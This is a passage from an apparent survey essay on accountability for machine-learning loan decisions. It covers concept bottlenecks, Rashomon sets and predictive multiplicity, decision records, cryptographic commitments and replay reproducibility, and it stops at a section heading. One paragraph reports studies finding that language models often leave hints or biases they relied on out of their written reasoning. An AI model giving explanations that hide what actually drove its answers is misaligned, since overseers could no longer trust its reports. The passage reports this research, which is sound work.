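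*XNNTab* (2025) gives some evidence against Rudin. Its neural network beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, though it tied with logistic regression on one. The paper also calls the network interpretable, because a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits the first one's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once) makes its features easier to name. People who care about readability may not consider a list of named features as good as a written formula.

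A bank that wants a readable model will also have to search for one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Some methods were consistently better at predicting a number, but no stable ranking emerged for choosing between two classes, such as repay and default. In those two-class tasks, the properties of a dataset didn't help to predict which method would do best. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

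A lender that wants to use a black box should have to show that it tried the alternatives. If half a percentage point of accuracy is worth a lot of money on a large loan book, the lender can state the figure and defend it.

Even then, several readable models may perform equally well but base their predictions on different reasons. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) notes that Leo Breiman, who named this the Rashomon effect, used it to warn against drawing conclusions from a simple model just because it fits. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) adjust the predictions of good models until they mostly agree, and suggest condensing the result into a single interpretable model. That model would be built as an imitation, but if the bank used it to make the decisions, its rules would be the actual reasons for them.

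### Concept bottlenecks

A formula is little use when the inputs are pixels or pages of bank transactions, because no single pixel or transaction means much. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a neural network first predicts a list of named concepts, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs, and a second model predicts the output from those concepts alone.

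Suppose the bank's network reads a year of transactions and answers three questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The second model is

total = 62 + 12 × steady income − 10 × repeated missed payments + 6 × savings.

For the applicant, the network predicts no steady income, repeated missed payments and no savings. Her total is 52, so the bank refuses her. A loan officer then notices that her employer pays her every three months, which the network misclassified as irregular work. He changes "steady income" to 1, the total rises to 64, and the bank approves the loan. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections could substantially improve accuracy, and that even without them their models were comparable to ordinary networks.

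Corrections are less straightforward when the network represents a concept with an internal number that has no fixed value for yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual solution of setting the number to the 95th percentile of its values in the data for yes and the 5th for no, so the officer's correction to yes counts as an unusually confident yes.

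Concepts also tend to be correlated. If the network's estimate of the applicant's income is wrong, its estimate of her savings may be wrong too, and the officer would have to correct both. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews some newer designs that learn these correlations, so that correcting one concept can update the others. This saves effort, but the new value for savings would be a guess based on other borrowers, so the officer should still check the applicant's account.

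### When a concept carries more than its name

The most serious objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage. Training pushes the network to make each concept predictable from its internal number, but doesn't stop the number from carrying other information. Suppose two applicants both have repeated missed payments and some savings, so each has a total of 58 plus 12 times the value for steady income. The network gives the first a value of 0.1 and the second 0.4 because their postcodes differ. Both values round to "no", so the officer sees identical answers on all three questions. But the totals are 59.2 and 62.8, so the bank refuses the first applicant and lends to the second.

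How the bank trains the two stages affects the risk. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) lists three options. In joint training, both stages learn together, so the network can learn to put useful extra information into the concept values. In sequential training, the second stage learns from the network's predicted concepts and can pick up any extra information they carry. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts, so it can't learn to use that extra information. But as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains, an independently trained second stage still receives probabilities when in use, so the 0.1 and the 0.4 would lead to different decisions.

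Another remedy is to pass on only a yes-or-no answer. One version draws the answer at random using the predicted probability, which would give the first applicant a 10% chance of a loan and the second a 40% chance. The decision would still depend on the postcode, and now also on luck. Rounding to the nearest answer would treat these two applicants alike, but it would discard genuine uncertainty about the answer.

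*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* also examined which parts of the input the concepts depended on, and found nothing that corresponded to the concepts' meaning. This finding relies on after-the-fact explanation methods, which Rudin would distrust, so it is more a warning than a proof. It does suggest that a bank should test its concepts, for instance by changing an applicant's postcode and checking that "steady income" stays the same.

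Closing the leaks can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts omits something important. Some designs let extra information reach the output by another route, but then a person can no longer correct one concept in isolation. The problem is mildest where experts agree on the relevant concepts, as with X-rays. Rudin points to a similar success with networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they came from. Open-ended text is harder, since nobody can list in advance every concept an answer might need.

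### Readable parts in an unreadable whole

A pipeline can be hard to follow even if every component is simple. Anyone could read one decision tree with eight possible results, but a chain of ten such trees has 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, routes through it. Rudin replies that a logical model can be large as a whole and still give a short explanation for each case. An applicant follows only one route, so with three questions per tree, her explanation has 30 steps.

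That is a fair answer for the applicant, though 30 steps is a lot to read. It helps the bank less, because the bank needs to know how the components behave together. When the bureau changed its definition of a missed payment, for instance, both published formulas would have stayed the same and remained readable, because the fault was in the meaning of the number passed between them.

### Text between language models

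Pipelines built from language models often pass text between components, and anyone can read it. One model might summarise the applicant's transactions as "irregular income, two missed payments, little saved", and a second might recommend a decision. The summary works like a concept bottleneck with no fixed list of concepts. An officer can correct a phrase in it and rerun the second model.

If the second model receives nothing else about the applicant, the summary contains every fact about her that can affect its recommendation. But it doesn't show which of those facts the model used. Randl and colleagues' generators often ignored the document their retriever ranked first. The summary also doesn't show why the first model chose those facts, and asking the models for their reasons may not answer either question.

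Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often but hardly ever mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested models that reason at length in writing before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint in the question, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

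Editing the text is a better test because it changes what the second model receives. If the bank removes "irregular income" and the recommendation changes, the phrase mattered. The phrase may still have counted even if the recommendation stays the same, since two missed payments could be enough for a refusal on their own.

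## The view that an explanation should cover all equally good models

A bank that follows Rudin's advice may find several readable models that are equally accurate. Its refusal letter can then explain the chosen model correctly without mentioning that another would have worked just as well. Some researchers think an explanation should include this fact.

The idea goes back to Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman imagined a statistician with 30 variables who wants the best regression equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three possible equations, and the first two had no variables in common, so they gave different pictures of which variables mattered. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after a Japanese film in which four witnesses describe the same crime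 differently.

### Which models count as equally good

The Rashomon set is

R = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all linear models with three inputs, and f is any model in it. L(f) is the model's loss, for example its error rate on past loans. f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and ε is the extra loss that the bank will tolerate. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) replace f* with any reference model, such as the rule an organisation already uses.

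Suppose five models have error rates of 20.0%, 20.4%, 20.9%, 21.8% and 24.0%. The set contains two models if ε is 0.5 percentage points, three if ε is 1 percentage point, and four if ε is 2 percentage points. Even if ε is zero, the set can contain more than one model, since several can tie for the lowest error rate.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends an ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use. An error rate of 20% measured on 1,000 loans has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a model measured at 21% could easily be the better one. On 100,000 loans the margin is a quarter of a point, so the bank has less reason to treat the two models as equals.

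*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that how much good models conflicted also varied considerably with the performance measure used to define the set. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, allow the definition to use several measures at once, so a bank could require similar profit and fairness as well as similar accuracy. Because they compare models in pairs, a model can match a second, and the second a third, without the first matching the third. With a threshold of one percentage point, for example, a model with 20% error matches one with 21%, which matches one with 22%, but the first and last don't match. Comparing every model with a fixed reference model avoids this problem.

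Lenders that train a model jointly may also disagree about which models are good. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own customers' records and shares only model updates. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) defines one set of good models by average performance, another by the agreement of a chosen share of participants, and a separate set for each participant. If a model's error rate matches the reference model's at two banks and is 3 points higher at a third, the average gap is only 1 point. The group might count the two models as equally good, even though the third bank's customers bear all the extra mistakes.

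### Counting the people affected

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models of nearly equal accuracy disagree about individual cases. Marx and colleagues measure it in two ways, which an example with ten applicants can illustrate.

| Applicant | Model in use | Rival A | Rival B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 to 10 | right | right | right |

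Each model makes one mistake. Because the only outcomes are a loan and a refusal, a right and a wrong prediction for the same person are opposites. Rival A therefore reverses the outcomes of applicants 1 and 2, and rival B those of applicants 2 and 3. Ambiguity is the share of people whose outcome at least one rival would reverse, here 3/10. Discrepancy is the largest share that a switch to any single rival would reverse, here 2/10. In symbols, with f₀ for the model in use and xᵢ for the data on person i,

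ambiguity = (1/n) Σ max 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)].

The sum is over all n people, the maximum is over all f in R, and the bracket equals 1 if the two models disagree and 0 if they agree. The reversals counted in ambiguity can come from different rivals for different people, whereas those counted in discrepancy must all come from the same rival.

Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error rate, plus ε. The rivals in the example reach that limit, which is 2 × 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. Ambiguity can be much higher. Marx and colleagues construct a case with four tied models in which any switch changes half the predictions, but every person's outcome depends on which model the developer picks.

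To calculate ambiguity, they use a solver to find, for each person, the most accurate linear model that reverses that person's predicted outcome. The person counts toward ambiguity if that model's error is within ε of the best model's. They applied this method to eight US datasets on rearrests and missed court dates. With ε set to one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. On one dataset drawn from COMPAS records, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

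Those figures are high partly because the outcomes were hard to predict. The best linear model on the COMPAS data was wrong about a third of the time, which left a lot of room for equally good models to disagree. A lender that makes fewer errors should expect lower discrepancy. But simpler checks can miss much of the disagreement. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings to the same data, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A bank that trains a few models and sees little disagreement has not shown that its customers would get the same outcomes from other equally good models.

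The conflict also affects some groups more than others. For violent rearrests, ambiguity was 72.9% among African Americans and 37.2% among white people. For rearrests, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports ambiguity of 98% among Hispanic people, 49% among white people and 39% among African Americans. Which group is most affected evidently depends on the data and the method, so a lender would have to measure ambiguity by group among its own customers.

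The bank could look for the most accurate model that would have given the refused applicant a loan. If that model's error is well above the tolerance, her refusal does not depend on the bank's choice among good models. But this test is informative only if the class F is limited. If F allows very detailed rules, the bank could copy its present model and add an exception for her alone. The copy would match the original on every past loan, so its measured error would be identical. The bank could do the same for any applicant, so every refusal would count as ambiguous. Ganesh and colleagues describe good models as those likely to reach deployment, which would exclude the copy, but somebody still has to decide which models are likely to be deployed.

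### A range of importance for each input

Fisher and colleagues use the Rashomon set to study inputs. They scramble one input, so that each person has a value belonging to someone else, and calculate

reliance = loss with the input scrambled / ordinary loss.

A reliance of 1 means the model predicts equally well without the information, and 2 means its loss doubles. They then report the lowest and highest reliance among all the good models.

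Suppose each model gives the twin income records from payroll and tax returns weights of w and 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. Suppose also that income has a variance of 1 and the model's ordinary squared error is 1. Scrambling the payroll record raises the loss to 1 + 2w², so reliance on that record ranges from 1, for models that ignore it, to 3, for models that ignore the tax record instead. Scrambling both records together raises the loss to 3 for any w. The bureau could then report that every good model relies heavily on income, but that a model can be good without using the payroll record.

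The range changes with F here as well. If the bureau allowed weights of 3 and −2, which also add up to 1, the upper end for payroll would be 19.

A range can give some information about a secret model. Fisher and colleagues had the scores from COMPAS but not the model, so they looked at a broad class of models that predicted the scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate imitations relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does. ProPublica made the stronger assumption that a single linear imitation had the right form. If the bank knows its customers' payment histories, it could use the bureau's past scores in the same way to estimate how much the bureau relies on missed payments.

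The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Fisher and colleagues worked out procedures for linear and kernel models, and left neural networks as an open problem. The result is also an average over many people, so an applicant who learns that reliance on missed payments lies between 1.4 and 2.1 still doesn't know how much her own two missed payments mattered.

### Keeping only what the models agree on

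Gabriel Laberge and co-authors apply a stricter filter to attributions, keeping a statement only if it holds for every good model. Suppose three good versions of the lending pipeline give these shares for the refused applicant:

| Input | First version | Second version | Third version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | −6 | −7 | −8 |
| Income | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| Balance | −4 | −5 | −3 |

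All three inputs counted against her in every version, and missed payments always counted most. The order of income and balance varied between versions, so the letter would not rank one above the other. Adding a fourth good version can remove statements from the letter but never add any. If it gave −4 to missed payments and −6 to balance, the letter could no longer name a main reason.

More training data can reduce disagreement between explanations. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained several kinds of well-performing models on five public datasets, including one on German credit applicants, and compared their SHAP explanations. The explanations varied a lot with fewer than 128 training cases and gradually converged as the number grew. Inputs that duplicate each other would remain a problem at any sample size.

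This method leaves out the bank's actual reason, which the applicant needs to find any mistake in her records. The agreed statements describe what the data support, which she also needs if she wants to argue that the bank relied too confidently on its model. A good letter would include both and label them clearly.

### Declining to decide

Breiman suggested combining many models to reduce the instability. A majority vote among the three models in the ten-applicant case would get every applicant right, because no two models share a mistake. Real models often share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

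Emily Black and co-authors proposed selective ensembles, which abstain when the vote among their models is too close. The bank retrains its model several times and acts only on a clear majority. It could set the threshold by calculating how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. Ten tosses split 9–1 or more unevenly about 2% of the time, and 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. With a limit of 5%, the bank would act when at least nine of ten models agree and send the applicant to a loan officer when only eight do.

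The bank then has to pay for ten rounds of training and for the officer. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) doubt that repeated training is practical for large systems, such as those the recruitment company HireVue uses to assess video interviews. They add that anything arbitrary in how a dataset was collected affects all the models trained on it, so even a unanimous vote can be arbitrary.

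Abstaining is honest and useful because it lets the applicant know that the evidence about her is weak. But a person must then make the decision, and a colleague might decide differently. Even a unanimous refusal doesn't establish why she was refused, since ten models can reject the same applicant for different reasons.

### Making the models agree

Another response is to change the predictions. Haghighat and colleagues build on a 2023 argument by Aaron Roth and co-authors that when two models disagree substantially about a group of people, at least one must be wrong about that group, and checking the predictions against outcomes can show which.

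Suppose one model predicts that 30% of a group of borrowers will default, a second predicts 50%, and the average over all the good models is 40%. In a validation set, which the developers kept out of training, 35% of the group defaulted. If the second model has the larger error there, the method shifts its predictions by

z = λ (35 − 50) + (1 − λ)(40 − 50),

where λ sets the weight of the real outcomes against that of the consensus. With λ = ½, z is −12.5 points and the corrected prediction is 37.5%. The method keeps the correction only if it reduces the model's error on the group, then moves on to other pairs that disagree.

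Haghighat and colleagues tested this on four datasets, with 25 good models for each. They counted how often two models' predictions differed by more than five percentage points, and reconciliation cut that rate by 91% to almost 100%. Reconciliation was slightly more accurate than averaging the models on three datasets and slightly less accurate on COMPAS.

Making the models agree reduced their error, measured against the outcomes of similar people, by only 1% to 5%, because reconciliation does not correct a bias that the models share. A second step, local patching, corrects each model wherever its errors on similar past cases are mostly in one direction. This reduced the error further, but the two steps together were less accurate than plain averaging on all four datasets.

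Their third step, outlier correction, is harder to defend in lending. It reverses the recorded outcome of training cases that contradict a confident consensus among the models. If most models predicted that a borrower would default and she repaid, the corrected data would list her as a defaulter. Some of these records are clerical errors, but others are accurate records of unusual people for whom the models' predictions were wrong. A lender that reverses the accurate records destroys its evidence of those wrong predictions.

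Reconciliation also creates a new difficulty in explaining the applicant's prediction, which may now result from dozens of successive corrections, each based on a different group of past borrowers. Condensing the outcome into one readable model would help, but the letter would still need to say that other good models gave different predictions for her before the corrections.

### Justifying the refusal

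Suppose the bank's model gives the applicant a total of 52 and refuses her a loan, but an equally accurate model would have given her 61 and approved it. Haghighat and colleagues report that Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas see a problem of justification in such cases. The bank can defend its model by citing its accuracy, but accuracy is no reason to prefer it to the model that would have approved her.

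How serious this is depends on why the bank chose its model. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi distinguish intentional choices, which developers make for their known effects, from conventional choices, which follow habit or convenience, and arbitrary choices, such as a random seed. If the bank chose its model because it treats two groups more equally, it can give the applicant that reason, even if she disputes it, but it has no reason to give if the two models differ only in their seeds.

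Marx and colleagues suggest that developers consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable outcome. That could be expensive for a lender. If 100 applicants have conflicting predictions and half of them would repay, lending to all of them adds 50 good loans and 50 bad ones. If a bad loan loses ten times what a good one earns, the lender's net loss equals the profit on 450 good loans. It seems more reasonable to ask the lender to have a person review the 100 cases and to tell the applicants that their cases were close.

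The existence of equally good models also weakens a lender's legal defences. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Allocation Multiplicity* that a US company can defend a model with discriminatory effects by showing that it serves a business necessity, but may still be liable if the plaintiffs show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, writing about hiring under Canadian law, argue that greater arbitrariness for a protected group can itself count as an adverse impact. On that view, unequal ambiguity of the kind Marx and colleagues measured would matter even if both groups had the same rate of favourable outcomes.

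### The same refusal at every bank

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman deny that arbitrariness is wrong in itself. Jain and colleagues report that the two define a model as arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, so a model from the Rashomon set is not arbitrary under their definition. They are concerned about a single system whose decisions repeatedly exclude the same people.

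Suppose the applicant would get a loan under half of all the good models, and she applies to five banks. If each bank picks a good model independently, the chance that all five refuse her is (½)⁵, or about 3%. If all five use the same model, it is 50%. The expected number of offers is 2.5 in both cases, but in the second she gets either five offers or none. The risk of being refused everywhere seems to be the worst part of her position, since a single refusal would waste only an afternoon if another bank made her an offer.

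Creel and Hellman suggest that decision-makers pick at random from the good models. In a pipeline, this works only to the extent that the components differ. If five banks chose their own models at random but all bought an applicant's score of 500 from the same bureau, her chances at the five banks would still rise and fall together. To avoid this, the random choice would have to include the bureau's model, or the banks would have to use different bureaus.

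Their argument doesn't fully answer the complaint about justification. An applicant who can go elsewhere has suffered less, but she may still reasonably ask why this bank refused her. "Our model serves our purposes" is a poor reply when another model would have served them equally well.

### Drawing lots

Jain and co-authors go further and argue for deliberate lotteries when qualified people outnumber places. In their earlier proposal, a decision-maker uses the good models to measure how much the predictions for each person vary, and randomises the decisions for people whose predictions vary a lot.

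Whether there is a case for a lottery for the refused applicant depends first on the range of totals that good models give her. If the totals run from 47 to 58, all the models lead to refusal and there is no case for one. If they run from 47 to 63, some of them would lead to approval, and a lottery would at least make explicit the part that chance already plays. Lending is not a typical case of scarcity, though, because a bank can usually make another loan if it expects repayment. Winning a loan also may not benefit someone who then defaults. A lottery would be easier to defend for a subsidised scheme with 100 loans and 150 applicants who all seem able to repay.

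Choosing a model at random is no substitute for choosing people at random. Jain and colleagues give an example with ten candidates, six of them qualified, and five places. Two good models each select four qualified people and one unqualified person, but there are 15 × 4 = 60 selections with the same result, and the models find two of them. In a case study of healthcare, the allocations that they recovered from good models were unrepresentative of all the equally useful ones, and the same people tended to miss out. (Nobody can pick from the 60 on purpose, because a decision-maker doesn't know in advance who is qualified. The count shows how little the models explore, not what a clinic could have done.)

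One of their explanations is bias in the data, which can make every good model rate some qualified people as risky. The applicant whose employer pays her every three months could be one of them. If the records make such pay look like irregular work, all the good models may refuse her for the same mistaken reason. Her ambiguity would then be zero, a selective ensemble would refuse her rather than abstain, and reconciliation would correct nothing.

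## The view that accountability should rest on records and tests

Some researchers rely more on records and tests than on explanations. In their view, a bank can account for refusing a loan by proving which procedure it followed and how it tested that procedure, even if nobody can explain the model's inner steps. One reason is that a loan officer can discover a mistake, even one that every good model shares, by looking up how the system classified the applicant's pay.

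Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call the first half of this "procedural regularity". For a bank, it would mean that

- the bank applies the same rule to every applicant
- it fixes and records the rule before it knows who will apply
- the rule and an applicant's data are enough to reproduce her result
- nobody with an interest in the outcome controls any random numbers that affect it.

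Proponents of this view doubt that publishing source code would provide accountability. Training code shows how a model learned but not the rule it ended up with, and a bank may have good reasons to keep that rule secret, such as stopping applicants from gaming it. Even if the bank published the rule, an applicant would not know whether the bank had applied it to her.

### A record of one loan decision

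Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, want organisations to record the chain of data and actions that leads to a decision, and what the decision then sets off elsewhere. They compare this to tracking parts through a supply chain. For the refused applicant, with some invented details, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Data | Income 30,000 (payroll file), 2 missed payments (lenders' reports), balance 1,000 (bank's own accounts) |
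| Model versions | Bureau model 4.2, bank model 7 |
| Settings | A payment counts as missed after 30 days |
| Results along the way | Score 500, total 52 |
| Threshold | 60, set by the credit committee when the limit was 60 days |
| Human actions | Officer confirmed the refusal without changes |

Read together, the entries for settings and threshold reveal that the cut-off is older than the 30-day limit.

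In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues distinguish between records a system produces, which describe what it did, and records about the system, such as test results and risk assessments. Most of the records in the table are of the first kind. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll asks for both kinds because he wants to know how and why people built a system as well as what it did. The bank would have to add who picked model 7, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. It would also have to keep old versions. *Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, 2018), a checklist from the software company Immuta and the Future of Privacy Forum, includes the question of whether developers can replicate the model they first deployed as well as the current one.

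Some record-keeping is already common. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. But 16% reported problems in the records, including missing details and irrelevant material. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience, so these figures are only a rough guide.

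Complete chains are probably much rarer. Singh and colleagues warn that an organisation can usually no longer track data once it enters another organisation's system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, notes that earlier research described what should be traceable but did not map where tracing fails in a large deployed recommender.

### Sealing the rule in advance

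A record is weak evidence if the bank can rewrite it. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are ordinary files that anyone with access can edit. One participant in the 2025 survey described people who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. The bank puts its rule in a file m, picks a long random key k, and publishes

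c = H(k, m),

where H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Finding a different file and key that give the same string is not feasible, so publishing c in January ties the bank to its January rule. Working back from c to m isn't feasible either, thanks to the key. Without k, a competitor who knew everything in the file except the cut-off could hash a version for each cut-off from 50 to 70 and see which one matched.

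When the refused applicant sues in June, the bank gives the court m and k, and the court recalculates c. If the bank had raised its cut-off from 50 to 60 in March to exclude her, the strings would not match. If the bank claims to have lost the key, the court can assume that the file would hurt the bank's case, much as courts already do when a party destroys evidence.

So far the bank has proved that it had the rule in January, but not that it used it. Kroll and colleagues propose filling this gap with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The bank publishes separate commitments to the rule, the applicant's data and the result, and proves that applying the rule to the data gives the result. The applicant can check the proof without seeing the rule. The bank can also prove facts about the rule, for example that her score would have been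 the same if she were a man.

The proof doesn't show that the data are correct. If a clerk had typed two missed payments instead of one, the bank could still prove that it handled the false figure correctly. The proof also doesn't show that the rule is a good one, as Kroll and colleagues accept. A bank can apply a discriminatory rule consistently. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical constraints on the procedure can't guarantee unbiased results.

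Machine learning adds a difficulty because nobody writes the rule. A bank can commit to a file of weights as easily as to any other file, but a court that opens it will find only numbers. The hardest part is deciding which properties a learned rule should have. Kroll and colleagues say that policymakers would have to do this first, and developers could then design systems that can prove the rule has those properties.

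### Choosing the random seed fairly

Commitments are most useful when a decision involves chance, because any outcome of a lottery looks legitimate. In the subsidised scheme, which has 100 loans for 150 applicants, an official who wants ten friends to win can rerun the draw until they all do, then publish that result. All ten win in about 1.5% of fair draws, so he needs nearly 70 attempts on average, which might take a computer a few seconds.

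Kroll and colleagues propose that the software calculate all its random numbers from one recorded seed, so that anyone with the seed can repeat the draw. The seed should combine a number that the lender committed to in advance, a number from a trusted outside source, and something specific to the applicant, such as an identification number. The lender can't choose its number to get the result it wants, because it has to commit before it sees the others. It must also fix the order in which it processes applicants, or it could give its friends the positions with favorable random numbers.

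The main example used to support this view is the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. Its software appeared to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners and nobody could check the first. The 2012 lottery went wrong because of programming errors and lax management.

The same idea could apply to the random seeds used in training. A bank that trains 50 equally accurate models can quietly keep the one that most often refuses applicants from a certain neighbourhood. If it commits beforehand to the seeds and to a method for choosing a model, it can show that it did not pick the model to exclude a particular applicant.

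### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, the bank loads the recorded versions, data, settings and seed, runs the system again and compares the results. The two formulas in the loan example give a total of 52 every time. A replay that gave 58 would mean the record was incomplete or someone had altered it.

A large neural network can fail this check even if the record is honest. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not help, because it controls only the random choices, not the order of additions.

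The order of additions changes mainly because servers process several people's requests together in a batch to save time. Neural networks usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which may split up a long sum differently when the batch size changes. The output for one applicant can therefore depend on how many other requests arrived at the same moment. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits this diagnosis to a September 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines Lab. Many people had previously blamed rounding combined with the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations.

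Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested how reproducibly six text-to-image models generate images. When they repeated a run with the same prompt, seed and batch, every image they checked was identical to the last bit. When they generated an image alone and then as part of a batch, the two nearly always differed, although one model was unaffected in two of its three number formats. Changing the type of GPU could alter the image about as much as batching did. Most of the altered images were as good as the originals, but some were visibly worse, including some that contained digits.

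A bank could use the finding that exact replay worked, but it would have to log the hardware and the batch as well as the seed. Logging the full batch would be awkward because it would mean storing other customers' requests, but logging the batch size may be enough. Conde and colleagues tested one model by running the same prompt in batches of eight while changing the other prompts. The images differed in only 197 of 3,150 pairs in one run and in none of 7,675 pairs in a larger one.

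Engineers can also remove the dependence on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the basic GPU routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and got identical output from a language model in 1,000 runs. The first version reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56% drop in throughput when one request in a batch needs a reproducible answer, because the whole batch then has to use the slower routines. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it with a reproducible calculation, and redoing any part that fails. The amount of extra computation then depends on how many requests need reproducible answers. A bank could require them for loan decisions but not for its customer-service chatbot. Conde and colleagues know of no equivalent fix that anyone has evaluated for image generators.

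It is less clear how often this would change a decision. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or fragment and picking one. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that batching and hardware hardly affected probabilities near 0 or 1 but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A summary of the applicant's transactions is therefore most likely to change at words with probabilities in that middle range. If a rerun with another batch size turns her refusal into an approval, the bank has learned that her case was very close and should tell her.

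Replay is impossible if the model no longer exists. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that companies that offer models over the internet may replace one without changing its name. OpenAI provides a "fingerprint" that helps customers notice such changes, but it does not restore the old model. A lender that depends on an outside model would need a contract that keeps the old version available for as long as applicants can complain.

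### Testing over many cases

Replay checks one decision, whereas an audit looks for patterns across many. The simplest kind of audit treats the system as a black box. For example, an auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in gender and counts how often the decisions differ. Kroll and colleagues call this the least powerful way to examine software, because it is hard to find the cause of a difference without looking inside the system. They prefer auditors to see the code and test its parts separately.

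Burt and colleagues describe how a company can organise such checks. One team builds the model and documents its aims and assumptions. Other data scientists and lawyers review it before release, and a third group re-examines it at least every six months. Software also compares incoming data with the training data and alerts staff if the two diverge. That alert might have caught the bureau's new definition of a missed payment, since the average number of missed payments would have jumped. Burt and colleagues warn that no amount of testing can certify a model as free from risk.

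Safety engineers organise this kind of evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. The bank's main claim might be that its pipeline is fit for personal loans of up to 10,000. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support it. One might be that predicted default rates match actual ones in every income group, and another that an officer reviews every applicant with an unusual pay pattern. A regulator who found that the officer reviews only half of those applicants could reject the case without knowing anything about the model's weights.

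In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain why machine learning is harder to assure than aircraft software. Aviation engineers write down safety requirements, refine them at each stage of design, and check the finished software against them. Developers of learned models instead train, measure and adjust until performance is satisfactory, and in 2021 existing standards offered no basis for assuring the result.

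McDermid and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on performance tests alone. They compared two neural networks that predict when a hospital patient can come off a ventilator. The networks had similar accuracy (86.5% and 87.1%), but feature attribution showed that age and gender had almost no importance in the first and noticeably more in the second. The first also gave more weight to measurements that a clinician would normally consider. An auditor could have found the networks' different use of gender by altering that input and rerunning them, but only after thinking to try it. Attributions seem most useful here for deciding what to test.

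### What happened and why

One objection is that a log shows what happened but not why. The refused applicant can read that her score was 500 and her total 52, but still not know why the penalty for a missed payment is 50 points. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which deals with software written by AI agents, finds the same gap in engineering standards. One technical report defines traceability partly as the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing", but the traced record doesn't include an assessment of whether that reason is good.

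McDermid and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that explanation methods don't supply that kind of reason either. A Shapley value of −11 describes how the score affected the total, but it doesn't show that the bank was right to use the score. The applicant has to seek a justification from the people who chose the data, the model and the cut-off, and the record can at least identify them and preserve the reasons they gave at the time.

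This reply works well for the cut-off, which a committee discussed, but less well for the 50 points, which nobody chose. The bureau can say only that the number came out of training and that the model passed its tests. An applicant might accept that if the tests covered people like her. But to decide whether to clear a debt or save more before she applies again, she still needs an explanation or a readable formula.

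### Too much to read

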